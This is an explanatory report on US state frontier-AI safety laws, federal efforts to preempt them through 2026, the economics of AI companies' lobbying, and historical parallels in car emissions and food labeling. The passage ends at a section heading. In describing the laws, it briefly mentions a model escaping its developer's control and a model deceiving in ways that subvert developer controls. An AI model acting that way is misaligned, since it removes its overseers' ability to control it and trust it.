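# State AI Rules, Federal Preemption and the Incentives of AI Companies

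## State AI laws and the federal attempts to override them

In the United States, Congress and state legislatures can both make rules for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no general safety law for developers of the most capable AI models, though California, New York and Illinois each have one. Since 2025, members of Congress and the administration of President Donald Trump have tried several times to stop states from making such laws, but as of December 2026, no federal statute overrides these three. The state laws affect only a handful of companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

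Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. This overriding of state law is called federal preemption. It takes several forms, and how much of a state's law survives depends on which form Congress chooses.

### The forms of federal preemption

New York and Illinois require AI developers to report a serious safety incident to a state agency within 72 hours. Suppose Congress passes a law giving developers 15 days.

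If the federal law sets a floor, states can demand more, so the developer must still meet the 72-hour rule. If it sets a ceiling, states cannot demand more, so the 72-hour rule no longer applies and the developer has twelve more days to report. A moratorium bans state rules for a set period without putting a federal rule in their place, so the developer doesn't have to report to anyone until the period ends. Proposals of all these kinds often exempt generally applicable law, which covers AI only as it covers everything else. Under such an exemption, someone injured in the incident could still sue the developer for negligence.

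Congress can override state law explicitly in a statute, which is called express preemption. If the statute leaves the matter open, a court can still infer that Congress meant to displace state law, which is called implied preemption. A court will infer this if a company cannot obey both laws at once, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In the example, the developer can obey both by reporting within 72 hours, though its lawyers might argue that Congress chose 15 days to give companies time to investigate. A court may also decide that federal rules are so pervasive that they leave states no room in an entire field. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) cites nuclear power as an example. Courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, and state laws motivated by worries about radiation, but many other state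 laws on nuclear plants survived.

Apart from their form, federal overrides differ in how much state law they displace. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, while Congress cut back federal regulation of the same things. It left in place state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. The federal statute on medical devices is far broader. It forbids any state requirement that differs from the federal one, but it is part of a very detailed system of federal regulation. Bullock concludes from such cases that an override should be about as broad as the federal policy that comes with it. He also notes that for railroads, electricity, telecommunications and the internet, Congress overrode state law only after the federal government had worked out how it wanted to regulate.

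Bullock accepts part of the case for preempting state laws sooner. Early rules for a new technology can lock in bad choices, and a polarised Congress may get few chances to pass narrow corrections one at a time. He also thinks the federal government would ideally do most of the regulation of frontier AI, because the business crosses state lines. But in late 2025 he judged the fear of state overregulation speculative, since no state AI law then in effect placed a significant burden on developers.

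### What the three state laws require

The forerunner of all three, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state attorney general sue over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares state bills with foreign and voluntary rules, finds that in other states, too, the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that matched what the industry was already doing became law.

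The three laws have mostly the same structure. They apply to a "frontier model", which means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and the heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws address "catastrophic risk", which in California and Illinois means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, puts New York's threshold at 100 people and adds that New York counts only models whose computing cost more than $100 million. The risk must also arise in one of three ways: the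 model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

The developer's central duty is to publish a safety framework that explains how it will test its models for catastrophic risk and what it will do about the results. The framework must cover the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, and the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish material changes within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The developer still largely decides what the framework says, but the law requires it to have one, publish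 it and follow it.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
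| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Incident reports are meant to catch problems that a framework misses. According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), reportable events include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If people are in imminent danger, the reporting deadline in California and Illinois shortens to 24 hours. Both states also forbid retaliation against employees who report dangers or violations, and require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. From 2027, California's emergency services office will publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents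 reported to it.

Illinois has the strictest requirements for checking compliance. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it complies with the act and whether its internal controls work. It must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Attorneys general enforce the laws through civil suits. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the top tier's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

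Only SB 53 is binding in December 2026, and its practical effect is still unsettled. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

Industry and its allies in Congress describe the result as a patchwork of differing state laws. These three laws differ in the reporting deadline, the Illinois audit, some thresholds and the agency that receives the paperwork. The differences are fairly small, and a developer that reports within 72 hours and submits to a yearly audit meets the strictest version of both duties. The other 47 states have no such safety regime, so the feared patchwork of fifty conflicting regimes does not currently exist.

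### Federal attempts since 2025

The first and broadest attempt came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing virtually any law aimed at AI. As opposition grew in the Senate, the moratorium's backers renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted generally applicable laws, cut it to five years and tied it to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate still voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the bill. Bullock calls the proposal unprecedented because it would have overridden state law very broadly without setting any federal policy, and he expected that any successor would have to offer some federal rules in exchange.

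On 20 November 2025, Republicans tried again to override state AI laws, this time through the yearly defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They had published no text when they began, and Congress passed the bill in December without the override.

Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. Because a president cannot override state law by executive order, it set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal funds. The White House also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The order also called for a legislative proposal, which the White House published on 20 March 2026. The law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal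 a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists the proposal's seven priorities, from child protection to workforce training, with the preemption of "cumbersome" state AI laws last. The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her own draft, the Trump America AI Act. It would have overridden some state AI laws while preserving some state powers over consumer protection, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

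On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the exchange Bullock had anticipated in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents to the federal government and undergo audits by licensed outside auditors every six months. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The three frontier laws would have been "federalized", according to a document from Trahan's office cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general would have kept a role in enforcing the federal version.

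For those laws, the draft amounted to a temporary ceiling, and it is the source of the 15 days in the example above. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), shows that the draft copied California's 15-day reporting deadline, which would have replaced the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. The draft's audit provisions went beyond anything in state law. For a state rule on development that had no federal counterpart, the clause would have worked as a three-year moratorium. The clause's scope was also unclear. It spared laws on the use and deployment of AI, but FPF points out that many state laws do not neatly separate these from development. A chatbot law that forces a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release could be classed as either kind.

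Objections came quickly from both parties. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that on 16 June more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress asking it to remove the override. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned a floor into a federal ceiling while the technology was still changing fast. A commentary from LawAI, which also published Bullock's essay, advised Congress to reject the draft as written but called a version with a narrower override and stronger federal powers "an excellent first step".

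Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the June draft's override of state laws in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. The bill keeps the draft's frontier safety provisions and would put a new under secretary in the Commerce Department in charge of making rules and licensing auditors. Obernolte's office presents it as a uniform national standard on catastrophic risk that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, by which it mostly means differences that the sponsors fear will arise (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Capitol Releases reports that the override now covers only the catastrophic-risk issues the bill addresses. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed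 the June draft.

A narrower override would still displace the three frontier laws, because they regulate catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. It also finds that the June draft's whistleblower protections were removed. Employees could still report incidents confidentially to the under secretary, but nothing in the bill would stop their employers from firing them for it.

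Senators were meanwhile negotiating a stricter bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report on talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws, but how far was unclear because the senators had published no text.

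None of this reached a final vote before the midterm elections. By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that House committees had cleared over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, the White House and leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities instead. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation, meaning voluntary limits that companies put on their own conduct, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

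Two House proposals followed on 19 November: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, and an outline for a SAFE AI Act from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. It broke with the earlier federal proposals in its treatment of the states. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy saying that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Under such a law, Illinois could keep both its 72-hour deadline and its audit requirement. The sponsors have not yet published the bill's text.

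### Where things stand in December 2026

The three state laws remain law, and Congress has enacted none of the overrides. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry from September lists the July bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

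Democrats won the November elections and will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan many bills on AI systems and data centres, a sharp turn from a Republican Congress that had mostly promoted AI development and declined to restrict it. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were still debating the fastest route to new rules on 20 November, and that one senator had proposed a select committee on AI. The agency's newest report on the subject, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), dates from 4 December and also concerns Democratic plans.

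A new majority cannot settle the matter alone, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster and Trump can veto what passes. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration. A bare moratorium therefore looks unlikely. A federal safety law looks more likely than it did a year ago, and the main dispute would then be whether it sets a floor or a ceiling for state laws. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the real differences among state AI laws.

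AI companies have been involved in this dispute from the start, opposing some state rules and supporting others. Why do they lobby this way, and what would they do differently if Congress barred states from regulating AI?

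## Why a company would want state rules stopped, replaced or copied

An AI company judges a state safety law by how the law would help or hurt it and by what it expects to happen if the law fails. It may back a law it dislikes because it fears a stricter one, or fight a law it could easily obey because it expects better terms from Congress.

### What state rules cost

The most visible burden is complying with several states' rules at once. A company has to follow each state's bills, learn which agency requires which report, and track the deadlines. Much of this work costs a small company about as much as a large one, so it is a greater burden for small companies. Thierer (2025), a fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, stressed this burden in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, when he argued for preemption before a House subcommittee. The frontier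 laws mostly don't apply to small companies. For large ones, Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, calls compliance costs "a rounding error". He gives no figures, but the size of these companies makes the claim plausible.

Having one large state set the practice everywhere could cost a company more. A developer can easily send reports to Illinois and California on different days, but it cannot easily give each state its own model, because training a model is very expensive while serving one more user is cheap. If California required developers to train or test their models in a certain way, they would probably do so for the whole country rather than stop serving California. A developer therefore builds to the strictest rule in any state it cannot afford to leave.

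Companies also have to consider what states may do later. None of the three frontier laws gives the public a right to sue under its safety provisions, according to a law firm's client alert, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A later law could add such liability, or require a licence before a model's release. Legislators have already considered stronger measures. New York's frontier bill, as it stood in September 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents, according to a Carnegie Endowment assessment by Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*

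A rule that delayed a model's release could cost a company far more than paperwork, because new models bring in customers and a rival that releases first may keep them. None of the three laws makes a developer wait for a state's approval, so for now companies only fear this cost.

### What a company can gain from a rule

A rule also binds a company's rivals. If one developer spends two months testing each model for dangerous abilities and a competitor spends two weeks, the careful developer gives up about six weeks of sales on every release. A law that required two months of testing from both would remove this disadvantage and cost the careful developer almost nothing, because it already does the testing.

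The existing state laws do this only weakly, because a rival can promise little testing in its framework, though it can no longer publish a strict framework and ignore it. Crowell & Moring notes that the laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever it is based. It cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

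State rules can also benefit a company by increasing public trust. Customers cannot check a model's safety for themselves, and an accident at one company may turn them against the others. A developer's promises are easier to believe when a state can fine the developer for breaking them.

These gains help explain why the same company may fight one bill and back the next. A developer that already had a safety framework could oppose SB 1047, with its audits and lawsuits, and support the lighter SB 53 without changing its mind about regulation. It might also support SB 53 hoping that legislators would stop asking for something like SB 1047.

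### Why Congress may suit a company better than fifty legislatures

A company that defeats a bill in one state has to watch for it in the next. Suppose each of the fifty legislatures has a 2 percent chance of passing a very strict law in a given year. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one passed such a law would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The company would then be safer with Congress as the only rule-maker, even if Congress were five times as likely as any single state to pass the law. The true figure would differ because real legislatures copy one another and a strict law in California matters more than one in Wyoming, but the risk still grows with the number of bodies that can make rules.

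A federal ceiling is also hard to change, because anyone who wants a stricter rule needs a new act of Congress, and the Senate's 60-vote requirement makes such acts rare.

If a federal rule replaces state rules and turns out badly, a company cannot escape it. Fu and Phillips-Robins point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration. Both exist partly to make rules uniform across a national market, and critics accuse both of slowing innovation more than safety requires. A single regulator can hold up a new product nationwide. A company that asks Congress to override the states is betting that the federal rule will be milder than the strictest state's.

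### What preemption is worth to a company

If a hypothetical company spends $20 million on lobbying that raises the chance of preemption by 5 percentage points, the lobbying pays only if preemption is worth more than $400 million to the company. Five percent of $400 million is $20 million, the amount spent.

The fines in today's laws are far smaller than that. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so fines alone would justify the lobbying only if the company expected 400 violations, each with the maximum fine. Compliance would cost another $50 million over five years, assuming $10 million a year.

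Delays could cost much more. If a developer earns $50 billion a year in revenue and one model brings in $5 billion of that, holding the model back for a month costs about $417 million in revenue, which is enough to pass the threshold. Since no current law imposes such a delay, the company has to multiply the loss by the chance that a future law will. Suppose it sees a 25 percent chance that some state will adopt a licensing rule that delays four such releases by a month each. The expected loss is 0.25 × 4 × $417 million, or about $417 million. Adding the $50 million for compliance makes preemption worth about $467 million to the company, and almost nine-tenths of that value comes from avoiding a law that no state has passed.

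This estimate probably overstates the loss. It counts revenue rather than profit, many customers would buy a month later, and a rule that delayed every developer would not send customers to rivals. If the company permanently lost only a fifth of the delayed revenue, V would fall to about $133 million and the lobbying would no longer be worth its cost. But companies can split that cost, because preemption helps all of them. If five companies each paid $4 million, each would need a V of only $80 million.

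Even at that lower threshold, avoiding $50 million in compliance costs would not justify the spending. Companies that lobby for preemption on this scale must be worried mainly about future rules, unless current ones cost them far more than assumed here.

### Who should favour a moratorium, a ceiling or matching state laws

The form of preemption determines which costs a company avoids and whether it also loses the benefits of regulation. Imagine two large developers over five years. Developer A already tests its models carefully. A safety rule like today's would cost it $20 million, but it would gain $100 million because the rule would also bind its rivals. Developer B does little testing, so the same rule would cost it $200 million and bring it no gain. If state laws differ, each developer would pay another $30 million to keep up with them.

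Both also face an expected loss from stricter rules later. In this example, the loss is $400 million if every state writes its own law, and $200 million if the states copy one moderate law and are mostly content with it. It is also $200 million under a moratorium, because states can act again when the moratorium ends, and $100 million under a federal ceiling, which only Congress could tighten. All these figures are invented to show how the reasoning works.

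| What happens to state rules | Expected cost to A | Expected cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| States pass differing laws | $350 million | $630 million |
| States copy one moderate law | $120 million | $400 million |
| Congress turns that law into a ceiling | $20 million | $300 million |
| Congress passes a moratorium | $200 million | $200 million |

Both developers do worst when state laws differ, so companies with little else in common can complain together about a patchwork. But they disagree about the remedy. B does best under a moratorium, which saves it the cost of testing. A does best under a ceiling, which keeps its rivals bound and makes stricter rules less likely. If A thinks Congress will not act, it should encourage states to copy one another's moderate laws, which it should prefer to a moratorium.

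A's ranking depends heavily on the $100 million it gains from binding its rivals. Without that gain, matching state laws would cost it $220 million, and a moratorium would be the better choice. Neither developer has much reason to ask for a federal floor, because a floor leaves states free to add the stricter rules that both fear.

A moratorium that comes without federal rules might also fail in court. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that, under a Supreme Court ruling, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private parties there. Such a moratorium would also be unusual. In *Null Preemption*, Nash (2010) found that the federal government had rarely blocked state rules without adopting its own, though it was doing so more often by then. His example is the Environmental Protection Agency, which refused to let states limit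 greenhouse gases from car exhausts and set no federal limit either. Developer B might therefore settle for a ceiling if it doubted that a moratorium would survive in court.

### Carmakers and food makers turn to Congress

If this reasoning is right, an industry would resist regulation at first, then ask Congress for a uniform rule once several states are about to act. The legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian described this pattern in the 1980s, using early federal air pollution law as their example. DeShazo's *Timing and form of federal regulation* calls the idea behind this pattern "defensive preemption theory".

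California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that neither Congress nor other states needed to follow. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the industry called for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits. Van Orden writes in *National Emissions Standards Act* that carmakers publicly said car pollution was only an urban problem, although in hindsight they clearly preferred one national standard to many state ones.

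In 1965, Congress gave the federal government the power to set car emissions standards. *Control of Automobile Emissions*, by Kennedy and Weekes, two lawyers for Los Angeles County, quotes the Senate committee's report on the bill. The committee found the industry willing to accept national standards and warned that differing state standards could bring "chaos" for manufacturers, dealers and users. A federal health official had told the senators that designing separate engines for Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania would be maddening for a carmaker.

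The 1965 act did not expressly override state standards, and by 1967 several states were preparing to follow California. Carmakers then told Congress that the way they made cars required a single national standard. Congress barred the states from setting emissions standards for new cars, but after what Kennedy and Weekes call a "long and bitter battle" it let California apply for permission to keep stricter ones. A federal appeals court, quoted in the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*, later summarized the compromise by saying that the manufacturers had feared 51 standards and sought one, but ended up with two.

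Carmakers also learned that depending on Congress was risky. In 1970 Congress dropped the requirement that federal standards take account of cost and feasibility, and ordered cuts of 90 percent in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions by the 1975 model year. The industry lobbied hard against the change and said it could not meet the standards. The federal override of state rules stayed in place, so carmakers kept most of the uniformity they had asked for, but under much stricter standards than they had expected.

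Not every manufacturer wanted a national rule. Caterpillar, the leading producer of diesel-powered equipment, favoured state regulation in a letter described in the University of Delaware's history of the 1965 bill. It may have expected less trouble from the states than from Congress. The company also wanted a slower timetable and no emission limits written into the law, so it may simply have preferred whatever was weakest.

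Food makers followed the carmakers' path two decades later. In the late 1980s many states considered bills on nutrition labels. The Institute of Medicine's *Food Labeling* (1992) records that manufacturers made national uniformity a condition of their support for a new federal law. When a committee asked nine companies and two trade associations what the differences between state rules cost them, it received mostly anecdotes, according to the National Academies' *Issues Raised by States, Consumers, and Industry*. One large food processor had spent about $10 million on legal disputes with a single state. The committee estimated that the industry spent $80 million a year following state rules, assuming that 1,000 companies each paid one person $80,000 to do it. Some of that work would have continued under uniform rules.

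The companies had a better argument about distribution. Consumer groups suggested printing different labels for different states, but one warehouse often supplied several states, and companies had no efficient way to make sure each package went to the right state. In practice, a food maker had one label for the whole country, much as an AI developer has one model.

According to Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Nutritional Information to Reduce Chronic Diseases*, food makers also expected to profit from marketing healthy products under new federal nutrition labels. Congress required these labels on most packaged food in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990, which also overrode state labeling rules that differed. It left state food safety requirements alone and let states enforce the federal rules. After several states and cities required restaurant chains to print calorie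 counts on their menus, Congress made the requirement national in 2010, and many chains welcomed it.

The two histories fit the calculation well, but scholars tell them partly because the industries got federal laws. The theory looks less reliable where Congress did not act. An industry's wish for a uniform rule can get a bill onto the agenda without getting it passed. DeShazo saw the same pressure building behind climate legislation and expected the United States to adopt a national system of tradable emissions permits soon, but Congress never passed one.

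### Whether a patchwork exists

Uniform rules can serve the public as well as companies. Untereiner (2007) told a Senate committee that federal statutes protect the makers of cars, boats, pesticides, medical devices and many other products from differing state rules on labels or design, and that this helps create a national market. The argument is strongest where one product serves the whole country and a second version would be expensive. Fu and Phillips-Robins think AI model development is such a market, and that the case for federal rules is therefore stronger there than for most uses of AI. The federal government can also hire technical experts more easily than a state can, and it has classified intelligence that states lack.

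A second argument is that a state's rules can affect people who cannot vote there. If California's rules delay a model for everyone, most of the people who have to wait live outside California. Thierer argues on these grounds that California and New York lawmakers should not dictate AI policy for the nation. But a safeguard that prevents a catastrophic cyberattack protects people in Texas as much as people in California, and California legislators have as little reason to consider that benefit to Texans as they have to consider the harm a delay does them. States may therefore regulate catastrophic risk too little as easily as too much. This gives Congress a good reason to make rules, but little reason to block state rules without replacing them.

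Uniformity also has a drawback, because a single rule can't be compared with another. Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, defends the arrangement carmakers ended up with, in which one state may set stricter standards and the rest follow either that state or the federal government. California typically tightened its standards first, and federal standards followed within a year or two. This limited the number of rules carmakers faced while letting the country see how a strict standard worked before adopting it.

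How much state AI laws conflict is a separate question. In September 2025 Thierer warned of more than 1,000 pending bills, but many bills never become law. In 1990 the FDA tracked 109 state bills on food labeling, of which 11 passed, according to the National Academies committee on food labels. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 state AI laws passed in 2024. Most were narrow. Twenty-two states banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure.

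They judged that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not happened by September 2025. Only Colorado had passed a broad law with extensive duties for developers, and had postponed it to June 2026. They still thought serious conflict was possible, because several states were considering rules that went beyond transparency.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also describe how quickly one state's law can prompt Congress to act. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Barack Obama signed a far weaker federal standard that overrode it. No other state had such a requirement in force, but about half had considered one. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that overriding a single state's rule makes sense only if the rule is flawed, unusual and likely to become the national standard. They did not think any state AI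 law met all three conditions.

California signed SB 53 less than three weeks after the Carnegie assessment appeared, and New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. The three laws are the best test so far of whether states will impose conflicting requirements on developers, and they have not done so. Crowell & Moring advises developers that the main duties are similar enough for a single compliance programme. The differences add some work, but they do not create the conflict carmakers feared in 1967, when each state might have required a different engine.

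The fear of stricter rules has more evidence behind it. Illinois was the last of the three states to act, and Crowell & Moring considers its yearly audit the most demanding duty in any of the laws. Developers can comply with all three laws, but they can see that the requirements have grown with each state. Even so, OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill.

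## How AI companies have lobbied on state and federal rules since 2024

That endorsement was a reversal for OpenAI, which in 2024 had opposed a California bill that also required outside audits and in March 2025 had asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI laws. Anthropic's position has changed less, but in October 2026 safety advocates attacked it for circulating a federal bill that would override state laws the company had backed.

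### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than today's laws do. If a violation led to serious harm, California could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, a first violation could have cost the developer $100 million, compared with at most $1 million under SB 53.

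Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Senator Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and might drive engineers and companies out of California. He wanted the federal government to regulate frontier AI and warned of a patchwork of state laws, though no state yet had such a law. Meta objected mainly to the bill's effect on open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. It argued that a developer could not be responsible for what others later did with such a model.

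Google also opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the two investors feared that large developers would stop releasing the open models on which many start-ups build. Eight Democratic members of Congress also asked Newsom to veto it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), an opinion article by the law professor Oliver Roberts.

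In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. It objected mainly that the state could punish a developer before any harm occurred, under standards written by a new and inexperienced agency. In August an Assembly committee dropped the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe. It also lowered the standard developers had to meet, from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care". Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. The changes did not satisfy OpenAI, which sent its letter of opposition after the committee had made them. Newsom vetoed the bill partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, which includes a long interview with Chris Lehane, the company's chief global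 affairs officer.

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides, even though both had already published safety frameworks and so resembled the careful developer in the earlier example. Such a company's choice depends on how much it expects to lose from lawsuits and delays, an estimate outsiders cannot see.

### The request to the White House in March 2025

Six months after the veto, Trump was president and leading AI companies had, according to Axios (2025), gone from warning of dangers and begging for regulation to talking about growth and beating China.

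On 13 March OpenAI sent proposals to the White House science office, which was collecting ideas for an AI action plan. The company asked for "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states, as quoted by Roberts. In return, developers would voluntarily share data with the federal government. OpenAI's proposed framework would set no rules, according to Fortune (2025). Instead, a reworked AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested AI models, would give companies a single "front door" to the government.

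Roberts thought the request was justified and wrote that the patchwork had "already unfolded", but his evidence was mostly a count of pending bills. He also named actual state laws, though few of them dealt with the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

For a developer, this deal came close to a moratorium. In the earlier example, a moratorium suited a company that did little testing or gained nothing from rules that bound its rivals. OpenAI's request therefore suggests that in early 2025 it saw little value in rules for its competitors, or thought voluntary cooperation was the most the federal government would accept.

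OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress, so the White House could not grant the request alone. The National Law Review pointed out the footnote that December, when Trump was about to attempt preemption by executive order.

Google also supported federal preemption of state laws on frontier models in its submission. Anthropic's submission did not request preemption, but recommended that the government build up its capacity to test models for national security risks. When the House passed the ten-year moratorium, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it as too blunt in a *New York Times* essay. He wanted Congress to require transparency from developers, and accepted that such a federal standard could replace state laws. The careful developer in the example ranks its options the same way.

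### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act became milder

The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium, so developers still had to deal with state rules. A week later, in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced amendments that made SB 53 a disclosure bill for the largest developers. He drew on advice from experts Newsom had convened.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) reports that OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August, urging California to lead in harmonising state rules with emerging global standards such as the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed the EU code, so under this proposal SB 53 would have added little to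 its duties.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, with legislators giving up safety and liability provisions. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. The rewrite removed the release ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and made most of the remaining duties similar to California's. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents survived, but an audit requirement did not. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show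 Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit requirement to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the safety group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53. He said it had also weakened the RAISE Act, mainly by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI and has a grievance against the company, which subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. But Lehane supported parts of his account in the same article, saying OpenAI had been especially successful in shaping SB 53 and the RAISE Act through the governors, who worried that strict rules would lose their states a share of the AI economy. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any single interest had engineered the governor's decisions.

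The legislators' cuts fit the calculation well. The industry got rid of the release ban, which would have cost developers by far the most, and accepted the paperwork requirements.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

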